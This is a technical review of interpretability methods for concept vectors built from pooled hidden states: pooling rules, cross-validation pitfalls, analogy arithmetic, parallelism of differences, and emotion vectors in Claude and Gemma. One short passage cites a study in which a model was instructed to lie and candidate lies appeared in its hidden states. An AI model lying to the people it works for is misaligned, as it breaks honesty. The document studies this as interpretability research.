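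At the other extreme, causation, hedging, contrast and legal formality average between 0.39 and 0.41. Agarwal made the negative examples for all four by rewriting. Agarwal calls these scores near chance and concludes that the models do not represent these concepts linearly at the chosen layers. A method that used gradients to find the most relevant tokens scored no higher, which Agarwal takes as further evidence that pooling did not cause the low scores.

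However, a representation with no information about the concept should score 0.5. With 700 passages per class, the standard error at chance is about 0.015, so 0.4 is more than six standard errors too low. A likely explanation is that cross-validation may have separated passages from their rewritten versions. Agarwal split the passages into five parts, trained on four and tested on the fifth. The training data could therefore contain the negative version of a text about, say, a tax bill, while the test data contained the positive version. The direction would then associate that subject matter with the negative class and give the positive version a low score, because the two have nearly the same content.

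A simple model gives a rough size for this effect. Suppose the rewriting changes nothing in the hidden states, the pooled vectors vary equally along ten directions, and the split ignores pairs, so about 80% of test passages have their other version in the training data. The difference in means would then have an AUROC of roughly 0.41.

Two of Agarwal's results support this explanation. On these concepts, the start marker, which contains no subject matter, scored between 0.49 and 0.51 in Llama and Gemma. A small neural network, which can memorize passages better than a linear probe can, scored up to 0.18 lower than the linear probe. Agarwal attributes the lower score to overfitting, but overfitting on unrelated passages would move the score towards 0.5, not further below it. Keeping both versions of each passage in the same fold would show whether the explanation is correct. Until someone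 does this, the low scores are not good evidence that the models fail to represent hedging or causation.

Rewriting does not always lead to low scores. Frustration, which Agarwal also built by rewriting, scores about 0.87 in Llama with either mean or last-token pooling. If pairs were split there too, the concept was evidently strong enough to outweigh the effect of splitting them.

### Concepts for which the pooling rule mattered

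The concepts with intermediate scores are more informative about pooling, particularly those whose positives and negatives come from the same sources.

| Concept | Model | Mean | Last token | Last four tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity | Llama | 0.90 | 0.83 | 0.85 |
| Toxicity | Gemma | 0.92 | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| Film review sentiment | Llama | 0.88 | 0.93 | 0.91 |
| Film review sentiment | Gemma | 0.92 | 0.90 | 0.91 |
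| Frustration | Llama | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| Frustration | Gemma | 0.88 | 0.85 | 0.86 |
| Conditionality | Llama | 0.42 | 0.69 | 0.75 |
| Conditionality | Gemma | 0.42 | 0.75 | 0.81 |

Mean pooling is better for toxicity by about 0.07 in both models. An insult can occur anywhere in a comment, so a rule that covers every token has an advantage. For sentiment, last-token pooling is better in Llama by slightly more than the benchmark's 0.05 threshold, but mean pooling is slightly better in Gemma. A tendency for reviewers to end with a verdict could explain the Llama result, but then Gemma should show it too.

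Conditionality has by far the largest gap. Agarwal says that the winning rule beats the last token by 0.042 to 0.113 on each of the concepts with intermediate scores, but in the full results for conditionality, the last token beats the winning rule by 0.20 in Llama and 0.22 in Gemma. There is no reason to expect words such as "if" and "unless" to cluster in the last four tokens of a 400-token passage, so the rewriting may have changed how the passages end, for example their final punctuation. Mean pooling would dilute such a change, and the effect of split pairs could then push mean pooling's score below chance.

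### Signals across a whole text and at single tokens

The sampling-noise formula from earlier gives a rough rule for when averaging helps. Suppose a concept shifts $m$ of a text's $n$ tokens by the same amount and leaves the others unchanged. Averaging multiplies the shift by $m/n$ and the noise by $\sqrt{\rho+(1-\rho)/n}$, where $\rho$ is the correlation between tokens of the same text. The mean therefore separates texts better than a single affected token if

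$$\frac{m}{n}>\sqrt{\rho+\frac{1-\rho}{n}}.$$

For 400 tokens and a correlation of 0.1, the concept has to affect at least 32% of the tokens. This threshold assumes the researcher knows which single token to use, and finding that token is often the harder problem. Existing evidence suggests that language and toxicity affect enough tokens for averaging to work well. It also suggests that the effects of an instruction can be concentrated in a few tokens just before the model answers.

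Language is the clearest example of a property that is present throughout a text. In *Language Steering for Multilingual In-Context Learning*, Kirtane and Huang (2026) subtracted the mean-pooled hidden states of English questions and answers from those of their translations. They added the resulting vectors to English examples in a prompt to help the model answer questions in other languages. This raised the average accuracy of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on mathematics problems from 61.0% to 65.9%. Random vectors of the same length raised it to 62.4%, so most of the gain depended on the vectors' directions.

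Kirtane and Huang found that mean pooling consistently produced better steering vectors than taking the last token. But in the mathematics data, both versions contain the same English reasoning before the answer, and only the questions differ in language, so the last token was a poor place to look for the language difference. Agarwal's results also suggest that how well a vector steers can differ a good deal from how well it detects a concept.

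Results on company reports are less clear. Hazenoot, Ren and Zohrehvand (2026), in *Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations*, trained probes to recognize sentences about environmental, social and governance issues, using 2,000 labeled sentences for each. Last-token pooling gave the best accuracy for environmental issues (95.1%), while taking the maximum over tokens gave the best accuracy for social issues (92.2%) and governance issues (86.4%). Each figure is the best of twelve combinations of model and pooling rule, and each combination has a margin of error of 1 to 1.6 percentage points, so chance may partly explain which rule came first. For governance, a classifier based on word and phrase frequencies reached 85.6%, which suggests that much of the task is recognizing vocabulary. Each sentence came with an instruction about the concept, which could make the last token more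 informative than in ordinary text.

Hazenoot and colleagues also built paragraphs with a known number of sentences about the concept. The probe's mean-pooled score tracked that number better than the score from a method that built its vectors from last tokens. This result fits the algebra of averaging. If three of ten equally long sentences are about the environment, a linear score of the mean is 30% of the score for environmental sentences plus 70% of the score for other sentences. There is no reason to expect a last-token score to be proportional to the amount of relevant text. But the two methods also differ in other ways, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of pooling.

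Most evidence for signals at particular tokens comes from prompts that tell a model how to behave. In *Efficient and accurate steering of Large Language Models through attention-guided feature learning*, Davarmanesh, Wilson and Radhakrishnan (2026) built vectors for 512 concepts from pairs of prompt sets. In each pair, one set contained an instruction such as "Personify someone who is afraid of marriage" and the other did not. Every prompt ended with the same four chat-format tokens: a marker that opens the speaker label, the word "assistant", a marker that closes the label, and a line break. These tokens have nothing to do with marriage, but they can all attend to the instruction.

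| Type of concept | Opening marker | "assistant" | Closing marker | Line break | Chosen by attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fears | 75% | 9% | 10% | 12% | 73% |
| Love of a place | 77% | 7% | 20% | 23% | 78% |
| Personas | 46% | 25% | 63% | 33% | 63% |
| Experts | 36% | 14% | 55% | 34% | 79% |
| Moods | 73% | 79% | 99% | 97% | 99% |

The table gives the share of concepts that the vectors successfully steered in Llama-3.1-8B. Moving the reading position by two tokens lowers the share for fears from 75% to 10%, while for moods the later token is better. Davarmanesh and colleagues saw a similar pattern with the difference in means, so the pattern does not depend on their main method. "Last-token pooling" is therefore an imprecise description for chat models, because the result can depend on which token of the chat format comes last.

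The last column shows the results of choosing, at each layer, the one of the four tokens that attends most to the instruction. This raised the average to 78%, from 49% with the closing marker. The earlier study that supplied the 512 concepts had used the closing marker throughout. Choosing the best fixed token for each type of concept would give 73%, so most of the improvement does not require a separate choice at each layer. Choosing the token whose hidden state changed most in length and direction worked less well. Davarmanesh and colleagues suggest that such changes can come from position instead of the concept, which is plausible because the instruction shifts the positions of all later tokens.

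These experiments measure steering, so they do not show that the four tokens would differ as much in detection. But other evidence suggests that models do relevant computation at such tokens. In *Can LLMs Lie?* (2025), researchers told a model to lie and converted the hidden states at intermediate layers into word predictions. Candidate lies, such as "Sydney" and "Melbourne", appeared among the predictions at chat-format tokens before the answer began. An average over a long prompt would give these few tokens very little weight.

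Pooling may work differently on text that the model generates itself. Wang, Isola and Cheung (2026), in *The Truth Lies Somewhere in the Middle (of the Generated Tokens)*, asked Qwen3-14B to imagine the scenes in 1,024 image captions and recorded the last-layer hidden states of the 128 tokens it generated for each. They used a corrected version of CKA to measure how closely the similarities between caption vectors matched the similarities between a vision model's representations of the corresponding images. The average over generated tokens scored 0.410, higher than any single token position. Averages over the prompt tokens scored 0.184, about the same as the best single tokens near the end of the prompt. Averaging over generated tokens also helped with mathematics problems, science questions and proteins.

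Wang and colleagues conclude that different tokens contain complementary information. When they shuffled the pairing of captions and images as a control, averaging no longer helped, so averaging does not raise the score on all data. Every token could still contain a noisy copy of the same information, because averaging noisy copies would also help only when the pairing is correct. Captions of different parts of the same image provide better evidence for complementary information, because mixing the vectors worked better than using any one of them.

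Their result does not carry over directly to concept vectors, most of which come from text that the model reads. In such text, the activations of early tokens cannot reflect what comes later. This is a reason to leave them out, and some researchers average only from the 50th token on. The prompt's low score also partly reflects the choice of layer. Wang and colleagues found that prompt tokens do best at intermediate layers, while generated tokens do well at late ones. A comparison at a single layer could therefore favour one kind of text whatever the pooling rule.

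## Tests of whether differences are parallel across examples

If subtraction isolates a concept, the differences for separate pairs of texts should point in similar directions. For example, an angry letter minus its calm version should be roughly parallel to an angry review minus its calm version. In their survey of the linear representation hypothesis, Lee and colleagues found that much of the literature assumes this kind of linearity to justify its methods without testing it. The earliest tests used single words.

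### Word analogies

Mikolov, Yih and Zweig (2013), in *Linguistic Regularities in Continuous Space Word Representations*, proposed that all pairs of words in the same relation differ by the same vector. To answer "man is to woman as king is to what?", they compute

$$y=x_{\text{woman}}-x_{\text{man}}+x_{\text{king}}$$

and pick the word whose vector has the highest cosine similarity to $y$. In a toy space with two coordinates, let man be (1, 1), woman (1, 3), king (5, 1) and queen (5, 3). Then woman minus man is (0, 2), and adding this to king gives (5, 3), which is exactly queen. With vectors from a recurrent neural network, the method answered almost 40% of 8,000 grammar questions, such as "see is to saw as return is to what?". Guessing would get a small fraction of a percent.

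Mikolov, Corrado and colleagues (2013) got better results with word2vec, the method they introduced in *Efficient Estimation of Word Representations in Vector Space*. One version correctly answered 55% of questions about meaning and 59% of those about grammar. They mention in passing that the search for an answer leaves out the words in the question, an exclusion that turned out to account for much of the success.

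### What the difference contributes

Suppose we add an unrelated vector, (1, 0), to king in the toy space. The result is (6, 1), and the closest word is king itself. But if we exclude man, woman and king from the search, it returns the right answer, queen, rather than a word like "apple" at (−4, 2), even though we added the wrong difference.

*Issues in evaluating semantic spaces using word analogies* (Linzen, 2016) found that when a word2vec search could return any word, it returned the starting word (king, in the example) 93% of the time. With the best of three sets of vectors, the usual method scored 60%. Of the baselines that don't use the difference, picking the nearest neighbour of king scored 24%, and picking the word nearest to king plus woman scored 31%. The difference therefore adds 29 to 36 percentage points, or roughly half of the usual method's score. It adds much less for plurals,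 where the nearest neighbour alone was right 70% of the time. Subtracting the difference instead of adding it still found 45% of the plurals.

Reversing a question only flips the sign of the difference, so parallel differences should work equally well in both directions. In Linzen's test, reversing the questions lowered accuracy by 11 points on average, and from 69% to 17% for American cities and their states. Many cities share a state, so their differences from it can't all be the same.

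Rogers, Drozd and Li (2017), in *The (Too Many) Problems of Analogical Reasoning with Word Vectors*, tested the method on a harder set of 98,000 questions and found that it works best when the answer is already close to the starting word. They also tried to get from "marry" to "remarry" using the difference from each of ten other pairs, such as "acquire" and "reacquire". Only "apply" and "reapply" gave the right answer, while other pairs led to words like "fiancée" and "marries". The distance from "marry" to "remarry" was the same each time, so closeness cannot explain why only one pair worked, and the differences themselves must vary.

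Letting the search return the starting word makes the test fairer but also very strict. Suppose all word vectors have length 1 and the differences for two pairs have equal length. If we add the first pair's difference to the second pair's starting word, the result is closer to the right answer than to the starting word only if the angle between the differences is below 60 degrees (a cosine above 0.5). This is a special case of a condition that Fournier, Dupoux and Dunbar (2020) derive in *Analogies minus analogy test*. Differences could have a cosine of 0.3, far above chance in hundreds of dimensions, and still fail the test nearly every time.

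### The average cosine between differences

It is simpler to measure parallelism directly. Let $d_i=\phi(x_i^+)-\phi(x_i^-)$ be the difference for pair $i$. The average cosine over all $N$ pairs is

$$\bar c=\frac{1}{N(N-1)}\sum_{i\neq j}\cos(d_i,d_j).$$

The average cosine similarity between pairs of differences is 1 if all the differences are parallel and has an expected value of 0 if they are independent noise. An offset shared by all the activations, such as the one behind anisotropy, does not inflate this average, because subtraction removes the offset. Researchers have used this kind of average to predict whether a steering vector will work well.

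Fournier and colleagues measured $\bar c$ in word2vec for true pairs and for two kinds of control. One control shuffled the partners, pairing France with Beijing instead of Paris. The other combined categories that don't belong together, such as singular nouns and past-tense verbs. They also computed a pairing score, the AUROC for telling the cosines of true pairs from those of shuffled pairs.

| Relations | True pairs | Shuffled partners | Mismatched categories | Pairing score |
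|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inflection (student, students) | 0.295 | 0.111 | 0.147 | 0.851 |
| Word formation (mad, madness) | 0.156 | 0.088 | 0.120 | 0.679 |
| World knowledge (Athens, Greece) | 0.198 | 0.170 | 0.260 | 0.559 |
| Synonyms, opposites and similar | 0.031 | 0.015 | 0.093 | 0.539 |

All the control values are positive, and the mismatched categories for world knowledge are more parallel than the true pairs. If countries lie in one region of the space and capitals in another, any difference between a country and a capital will point roughly the same way. For world knowledge, most of the parallelism comes from this separation between classes. For inflection, the true pairs are clearly more parallel than the shuffled ones, so those vectors encode the relation between particular words.

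Two practical details can make $\bar c$ misleading. The pairs should not share texts. If two angry texts are each compared with the same calm text, the differences have an expected cosine of about 0.5 even if all three texts have random vectors. It is also important to compare pairs with each other and not with their own average. Fournier and colleagues show that, for differences scaled to length 1, the average cosine with the mean direction is

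$$\sqrt{\frac1N+\frac{N-1}{N}\,\bar c}.$$

With five pairs and no parallelism at all, this is 0.45.

A difference in means can be useful even when $\bar c$ is low. If $\bar c$ is 0.1, the average of 100 scaled differences has an expected cosine of about 0.96 with the true common direction, but most of any single difference lies along other directions. *Toward a Flexible Framework for Linear Representation Hypothesis Using Maximum Likelihood Estimation* models scaled differences as random draws around one mean direction and estimates that direction from their sum. Scaling each difference first keeps a few very long ones, such as those with a massive activation in only one member of the pair, from dominating the estimate.

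### Arithmetic on Llama 2's hidden states

Feucht, Wallace and Bau (2025), in *Vector Arithmetic in Concept and Token Subspaces*, tested whether the hidden states of Llama-2-7b support the same arithmetic as word2vec, which gives each word one fixed vector. They put each word after a fixed phrase, such as "She travelled to", and recorded the hidden state of its last token at a chosen layer. They then computed, for example, Athens − Greece + China and checked whether Beijing was the nearest neighbour among all the words in the task. The search could return the three input words, so Linzen's nearest-neighbour baselines would not work here.

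With raw hidden states, the arithmetic gave the right answer to 47% of the questions about capitals. Feucht and colleagues suspected that information unrelated to meaning was interfering, so to reduce it they used attention heads from their earlier work on how models copy text. Feucht's talk *Concept Heads for Vector Arithmetic* (2026) describes how they found these heads. For example, the word "cardinals" has two tokens, "card" and "inals". They took one head's output from a prompt in which the model was about to repeat the word and inserted it into an unrelated prompt. If this made "card" more likely as the next token, the head was copying tokens. If it made "inals" more likely one position later, the head was probably copying the whole word, and they called it a concept head.

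Each head $h$ has a value matrix $V_h$ and an output matrix $O_h$, whose product determines what the head would write if it attended only to a given hidden state. Feucht and colleagues summed these products over the top 80 concept heads to get a single matrix, the concept lens:

$$L=\sum_{h\in C}O_hV_h.$$

Multiplying every hidden state by $L$ before the arithmetic raised accuracy on capitals from 47% to 80%, about as high as when the model answered the questions itself after seeing five examples. Feucht and colleagues report that a similar matrix from the token-copying heads, the token lens, raised accuracy on spelling changes (such as code − coding + dancing = dance) from around 30% to around 80%.

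These results are good evidence that hidden states contain both meaning and word form, and that the two interfere when raw hidden states are added and subtracted. The researchers chose the heads because they copy text, not because they solve analogies, so the lenses are unlikely to be overfitted to the test. A lens built from all attention heads did worse on capitals, so multiplying by attention weights is not enough.

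A simple model shows how interference could have this effect. Suppose the change from country to capital has length 1, each word has its own spelling component of length 1, and all of these are perpendicular. Then Athens − Greece and Beijing − China have a cosine of 1/(1 + 2) = 0.33, well below the 0.5 that the arithmetic roughly requires. Halving the spelling components raises the cosine to 0.67. Averaging over 50 pairs would also help, because the spelling components would mostly cancel, leaving an average difference with a cosine of 0.98 to the country-to-capital direction. But averaging can't remove a spelling change that all the pairs share, such as adding "-ing".

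Meaning may not occupy its own subspace. The concept lens has full rank, so it reweights directions without removing any completely. Keeping only its strongest 256 of 4,096 directions worked about as well as keeping all of them, but no better. The lenses also didn't help with comparatives and superlatives, where the sum of all heads did at least as well. No single difference can represent opposites, because "possible" minus "impossible" would have to equal "impossible" minus "possible".

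The arithmetic does not show whether the model uses these differences. Feucht and colleagues speculate that it does, citing a 2023 study of GPT-2 Medium. In that study, Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick found that late feed-forward blocks output vectors that change the model's prediction from "Poland" to "Warsaw" when added to the hidden state.

### Analogies between sentences

Zhu and de Melo's *Sentence Analogies* (2020) applied the test to whole sentences, most of them made by changing a word or phrase in a template. For example, one analogy matches the pair "I've never been to Amman" and "I've never been to Jordan" with the same two sentences about another capital and its country. Averages of fixed word vectors scored 82% when the search excluded the input sentences and 41% when it included them. Pooled hidden states from BERT-Base scored 65% and 15%.

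The result for fixed word vectors adds little to the word tests. When two $n$-word sentences differ in one word, the vectors of the shared words cancel, so the difference between the sentence averages is the difference between the two word vectors divided by $n$. In BERT, changing one word also changes the hidden states of the other words, so BERT's lower score partly reflects how much those changes vary from sentence to sentence.

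Their pooling rule for BERT also makes the differences depend on sentence length. It divides the sum of the $n$ hidden states by $\sqrt n$ instead of $n$, so the global mean no longer cancels when the two sentences differ in length. One category pairs sentences like "The second article was long" with "The second article was longer than the first article". If each word is one token, the difference contains $(\sqrt9-\sqrt5)\mu\approx0.76\mu$, where $\mu$ is the global mean. The second sentence is also longer in other pairs in the category, so their differences would be partly parallel for this reason alone. BERT-Base scored higher on grammatical analogies (86%) than on semantic ones (45%), but so did the averages of fixed word vectors (90% and 75%), so length is probably not the main reason for the gap.

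Zhu and de Melo also tested entailment, using a model's vectors to pick the right sentence from among altered versions with words deleted, masked, negated or reordered. RoBERTa-Base scored 87%. But there is little reason to expect the entailment pairs to share one common difference, since "tracking" becomes "following" in one pair and "dicing an onion" becomes "cutting an onion into pieces" in another. The model might have succeeded just because intact sentences were closer to the starting sentence than altered ones. A baseline without the first pair would show whether the difference mattered.

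More recent models produce roughly parallel differences, though on a much narrower set of sentences. In *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, Zhang and McCoy (2026) used only sentences of the form "the actor will see the chef", with 77 occupations and five verbs. In ModernBERT, a text-embedding model, differences produced by the same change of subject had an average cosine similarity of 0.89. Sentence length can't explain this, since every sentence had the same number of words, but a result from a single template may not carry over to ordinary text.

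They explain the parallelism with a formula in which each word's vector $f$ combines with a vector $r$ for its role in the sentence. Up to a fixed linear map and a constant, the sentence vector is $\sum_i f_i r_i^\top$. Replacing "actor" with "chef" as the subject then changes it by

$$(f_{\text{chef}}-f_{\text{actor}})\,r_{\text{subject}}^\top.$$

Everything else cancels, so this difference is the same in every sentence. But making the same replacement in the object gives a different vector, because the formula then uses $r_{\text{object}}$ instead of $r_{\text{subject}}$. If the two role vectors were perpendicular, the two differences would be too (before the linear map). The formula accounts for at least 90% of the variance in three embedding models, and for 64% to 74% in the hidden states of three language models at the final period. If the formula also holds for ordinary text, differences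 may be less parallel when a concept appears in different grammatical roles.

A relation can also be regular without producing parallel differences. *Mapping Semantic & Syntactic Relationships with Geometric Rotation* (2025) models edits to sentences as rotations of their embeddings instead of fixed offsets. Rotating two perpendicular vectors in a plane by the same 30 degrees produces two perpendicular differences, even though the rule is the same. A low $\bar c$ therefore rules out a common offset, but not every consistent way of encoding a concept.

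### How a shared confound affects parallelism

A confound that occurs in every pair makes the differences more parallel. Suppose each difference contains the concept, with length $c$, a confound in a perpendicular direction, with length $f$, and independent noise with expected squared length $\sigma^2$. The average cosine is then about

$$\frac{c^2+f^2}{c^2+f^2+\sigma^2}.$$

If $c$ is 1 and $\sigma^2$ is 10, the average cosine is 0.09 without a confound and 0.5 with a confound of length 3. Someone who chose the dataset with the most parallel differences would choose the confounded one.

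The size of a difference also affects how parallel it is across examples. Mathewson (2026), in *Universal Conceptual Structure in Neural Translation*, studied a translation model's mean-pooled vectors for 101 basic concepts in 135 languages. For a pair of concepts, Mathewson subtracted one vector from the other in each language and measured how well the differences agreed with their average. The agreement was approximately $D/\sqrt{D^2+\sigma^2}$, where $D$ is the distance between the two concepts' average vectors and $\sigma$ is the typical variation between languages. Agreement and distance had a correlation of 0.84 across pairs. Unrelated concepts that are far apart can therefore have highly parallel differences. Related pairs still agreed more than unrelated ones after Mathewson adjusted for distance, so distance did not explain the whole pattern.

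Shuffling partners does not reveal a confound that affects the whole class. If every angry text is shorter than every calm one, this is still true after shuffling, and the difference in means doesn't change. The shuffled control is useful for relations like "capital of", where it tests whether France leads to Paris rather than Beijing. For a concept like anger, the researcher is looking for a separation between the two classes and needs to know what causes it.

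The four-version design described earlier for text length is more useful here. It provides some pairs in which the angry text is shorter and others in which it is longer. Between these two groups of pairs, the expected cosine is

$$\frac{c^2-f^2}{c^2+f^2+\sigma^2},$$

which is −0.4 in the example, compared with 0.5 within each group. If length had no effect, both values would be 0.09.

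## Emotion, persona and fine-tuning vectors built from pooled activations

Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) built vectors for 171 emotions in Claude Sonnet 4.5 by subtracting average activations over more than 200,000 stories. *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* describes the method and how the vectors performed in a long series of tests. Others have since repeated parts of the work in open models, so the evidence about what these pooled differences contain is unusually detailed.

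### The recipe for an emotion vector

Sofroniew and colleagues had Claude write one-paragraph stories on 100 topics, such as "A tenant receives an eviction notice". For each topic and each of the 171 emotions, Claude wrote 12 stories about a character who feels that emotion, 205,200 in total. The researchers told Claude not to use the emotion word or its direct synonyms, so the stories had to convey the emotion through actions, physical sensations, dialogue and circumstances.

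They then ran the model on the stories and averaged the hidden states within each story from the 50th token on. Averaging these results over the 1,200 stories for emotion $e$ gives $\mu_e$. The emotion vector is

$$v_e=(I-UU^\top)\left(\mu_e-\frac{1}{171}\sum_{k=1}^{171}\mu_k\right),$$

where the columns of $U$ are the principal components of hidden states from emotionally neutral text, enough of them to hold 50% of the variance. Most of the analyses use a layer about two thirds of the way through the model.

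Sofroniew and colleagues start averaging at the 50th token because the emotion should be apparent by then. This also leaves out the first token and usually the first period, so massive activations there do not enter the average.

Subtracting the average over all emotions removes whatever the stories have in common, including Claude's prose style and general emotional intensity. The "afraid" vector therefore represents how stories about fear differ from the average across emotions, not from calm or neutral text. Subtracting a shared average also makes unrelated vectors look slightly opposed, but with 171 emotions their expected cosine is only −1/170.

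They added the projection because things unrelated to emotion sometimes affected the scores. The neutral texts were dialogues between a person and an AI assistant, so the projection removes directions along which such dialogues vary, for example between programming and history questions. It may not remove directions along which stories vary. The main findings were similar without the projection.

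### What the shared topics control

The stories for each emotion cover the same topics in the same numbers, so differences in topic cancel exactly. For example, some stories about eviction notices express relief or amusement rather than despair. Banning the emotion words from the stories also keeps the vectors from simply detecting those words.

But a shared topic fixes only the premise of a story. A believable story about relief after an eviction needs a reason for the relief, such as a better flat, while one about despair might include an empty bank account. These circumstances vary with the emotion, so they remain in the difference. The same is true of stock gestures, such as a clenched jaw for anger or a racing heart for fear, and of form, if angry stories have shorter sentences or more dialogue. The recipe also doesn't match the stories for length. Sofroniew and colleagues acknowledge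 that some confounds from the stories probably remain.

### Tests on other kinds of text

The vectors generalized to text unlike the stories. In a large collection of documents and chats, the highest-scoring passages for each vector expressed the matching emotion. Sofroniew and colleagues also wrote 12 user messages that suggest an emotion without naming it. In one, meant to suggest desperation, the user has been unemployed for 18 months and has just received an eviction notice. In another, meant to suggest happiness, the user's daughter has taken her first steps. The vector for the suggested emotion generally had a high cosine similarity with the hidden state at the colon after "Assistant", the last token before the reply.

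These messages are in the first person and much shorter than the stories, so a vector that detected some feature of Claude's fiction would probably have failed. Vocabulary may have helped, though, because some messages contain phrases like "I want to scream" and "I feel terrible". All 12 messages also activated the "loving" vector, probably because the model was about to give a sympathetic answer.

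Another test changed only the dose in a message from a user who reports taking either 1,000 or 8,000 mg of Tylenol, says the pain is gone and asks for help getting more. The "terrified" score was higher for the dangerous dose, but only in later layers, and the difference was largest at the colon before the reply. Length, topic and format were the same in both versions, and the early layers showed no systematic difference at the digit itself, so the score must depend on what the dose means in context. The vector does not track the user's own emotion here, because the user also says "I feel really great". Sofroniew and colleagues interpret the score as the model's assessment of the situation.

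They also describe a probe that did well on held-out data but failed on other text. They wanted to find a direction for the emotion a character feels even when the character does not express it, so they trained a logistic regression classifier on dialogues covering 15 emotions. On held-out dialogues, its accuracy ranged from 39% to 83% depending on the type of scenario, compared with 6.7% by chance. On natural documents, its scores were very low, and even the highest-scoring passages had little emotional content. They suspect the classifier had learned quirks of the dialogues, which the held-out test could not reveal because the held-out dialogues had the same quirks.

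### Steering the model's preferences

To test whether the vectors affect behaviour, Sofroniew and colleagues had the model choose between pairs of activities from a list of 64, which included "be trusted with something important to someone" and "help someone defraud elderly people of their savings". They presented every pair in both orders so that a general preference for option A would cancel out. They then used the choices to calculate an Elo score for each activity, as is done for chess players. An activity's Elo score had a correlation of 0.71 with its score on the "blissful" vector and −0.74 with its score on the "hostile" vector.

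They then added an emotion vector, scaled to half the average length of a hidden state, to the hidden states of half the activities across several middle layers. "Blissful" raised the Elo scores of these activities by 212 on average, and "hostile" lowered them by 303. On the usual Elo scale, a model that had chosen an activity over some alternative half the time would now choose it about 77% of the time with "blissful" and 15% with "hostile". Across 35 emotions, the effect of steering with an emotion's vector had a correlation of 0.85 with the original correlation between that emotion's score and Elo.

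This is good evidence that the vectors control preferences as well as correlate with them. But it is weaker evidence for the individual labels, because all the vectors could work through a single direction for valence (how positive or negative an emotion is). Suppose each vector is

$$v_e=a_e u+w_e,$$

where $u$ is the valence direction and $w_e$ is everything specific to the emotion. If only $u$ affects preferences, emotions with a large $a_e$ will both predict Elo well and change it a lot when added. The two measures would then agree across emotions even if $w_e$ did nothing. To show that "blissful" has an effect of its own, a researcher would have to compare it with other vectors of equal valence.

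### Removing emotion directions

*Do Language Models Feel the Sentiment?* (Khan, Ather and colleagues, 2026) tests whether two small Qwen2.5 models use emotion directions when they classify text as positive or negative. It builds vectors for eight emotions from 7,417 labeled texts in the GoEmotions dataset. For each emotion, it mean-pools the activations and subtracts the average of the other seven emotions, which gives the same direction as subtracting the average of all eight. Unlike the Claude stories, these texts do not cover every topic under every emotion, so the vectors could also reflect differences in topic.

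A classifier given only a text's eight emotion scores predicted the sentiment of tweets with 88.7% and 90.7% accuracy in the two models, so the vectors contain information about sentiment. To test whether the models use this information, Khan and colleagues removed the eight vectors' span from the hidden states. As a control, they removed random subspaces of the same dimension, adjusting the strength so that both edits changed the hidden states by the same amount. Removing the emotion vectors' span lowered accuracy by 2.4 percentage points more than the control did in the smaller model and 1.1 points more in the larger one. On film reviews, the extra drop was about 0.6 points in both models and was not statistically significant.

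The models' accuracy in classifying tweets therefore seems to depend only a little on these directions. The information could also be present elsewhere in the hidden states, in which case removing one copy would have little effect. Khan and colleagues conclude that their results do not establish a mechanism specific to emotion.

### The same recipe in Gemma 2 27B

*Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model* (Hollowell, 2026) repeated the method on Gemma 2 27B, a Google model without assistant training. Anthropic did not release its stories, so Hollowell had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write another 205,200 from the same prompts. In a sample of 300 stories, Hollowell judged that 298 clearly showed the intended emotion, and none contained the forbidden word.

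In Claude, the first two principal components of the emotion vectors roughly match human ratings of valence and arousal (how intense or activated an emotion is), respectively. Hollowell's replication, which focuses on geometry, found much the same in Gemma. As a baseline, Hollowell also applied the method to Gemma's token embeddings, before any layer had updated them.

| Measure | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Gemma 2 27B, layer 31 of 46 | Gemma's token embeddings |
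|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation of first component with valence | 0.81 | 0.72 | 0.48 |
| Correlation of second component with arousal | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.18 |
| Variance in first component | 26–27% | 26.7% | 23.1% |
| Variance in second component | 14–15% | 13.4% | 14.5% |

The embedding baseline measures only vocabulary. If $f_e(w)$ is the average share of token $w$ in stories about emotion $e$, $\bar f(w)$ is its average share over all emotions, and $E_w$ is its embedding, the difference in means (before projection) is

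$$\sum_w\left[f_e(w)-\bar f(w)\right]E_w.$$

Word order and context do not affect the embedding vectors, yet those for "afraid" and "scared" already have a cosine of 0.960, compared with 0.987 at layer 31. The full tables of cosines between emotions for the embeddings and layer 31 have a similarity of 0.88, where 1 would mean identical. Sofroniew and colleagues expected that a simple embedding model might produce similar structure, and they treat the geometry as a sanity check.

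An emotion map with happy words at one end and frightening ones at the other is therefore weak evidence that a model represents emotions, because word counts can produce much of it. Tests that change only a number are more convincing for this reason. Arousal is the main part of the map that word counts may not explain, since the embeddings barely contain it. But Hollowell does not count arousal as replicated, because it appears as the second component only in later layers and with the full list of emotions. In random subsets of 27 emotions, the median correlation between the second component and arousal was 0.43.

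Hollowell also found that pairs of vectors with high cosines tend to have high scores on the same tokens of natural text. The correlation between the two measures was 0.907 over all pairs of emotions. Hollowell takes this as evidence that the geometry holds outside the stories, but it may mostly follow from algebra. If hidden states have covariance $\Sigma$, the scores of two vectors across tokens have the correlation

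$$\frac{v_i^\top\Sigma v_j}{\sqrt{v_i^\top\Sigma v_i}\,\sqrt{v_j^\top\Sigma v_j}}.$$

If hidden states varied equally in all directions, this would equal the cosine between $v_i$ and $v_j$, even for meaningless vectors. Applying the same random rotation to all 171 vectors would preserve their cosines, so repeating the test with the rotated vectors would show how much agreement to expect from meaningless vectors.

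### Where the scores peak

Single-token scores are harder to interpret than passage scores. Hollowell ran Gemma on 47,274 natural documents and recorded the highest-scoring token for each vector. For 90 of the 171 vectors (52.6%), this token was a number, a punctuation mark, whitespace or a function word such as "the". Hollowell did not judge whether the remaining tokens fit the emotion, so the share of vectors with an irrelevant top token may be higher.

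Random directions peaked on such tokens even more often than the emotion vectors did in the same comparison (66.0% versus 51.5%). This may be partly because tokens with unusually long hidden states can have extreme scores along almost any direction. The most common type of peak was on a digit in a placeholder for a person's name. In "NAME_1 was overjoyed", for example, the highest score is on the "1". Hollowell notes that this could be an artifact of the placeholders, or that the model could be storing a summary of the sentiment there, as earlier research found for punctuation and names.

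Related vectors also often peaked in the same places. Eight of the ten joy vectors peaked on the same digit in the same document. The 20 highest-scoring passages for each of 16 fear vectors contained only 72 different peaks. Hollowell says the fear vectors behave like a single racing-heart detector on their highest-scoring passages. Small geometric differences between the "frightened" and "scared" vectors may therefore have little effect on which text scores highest.

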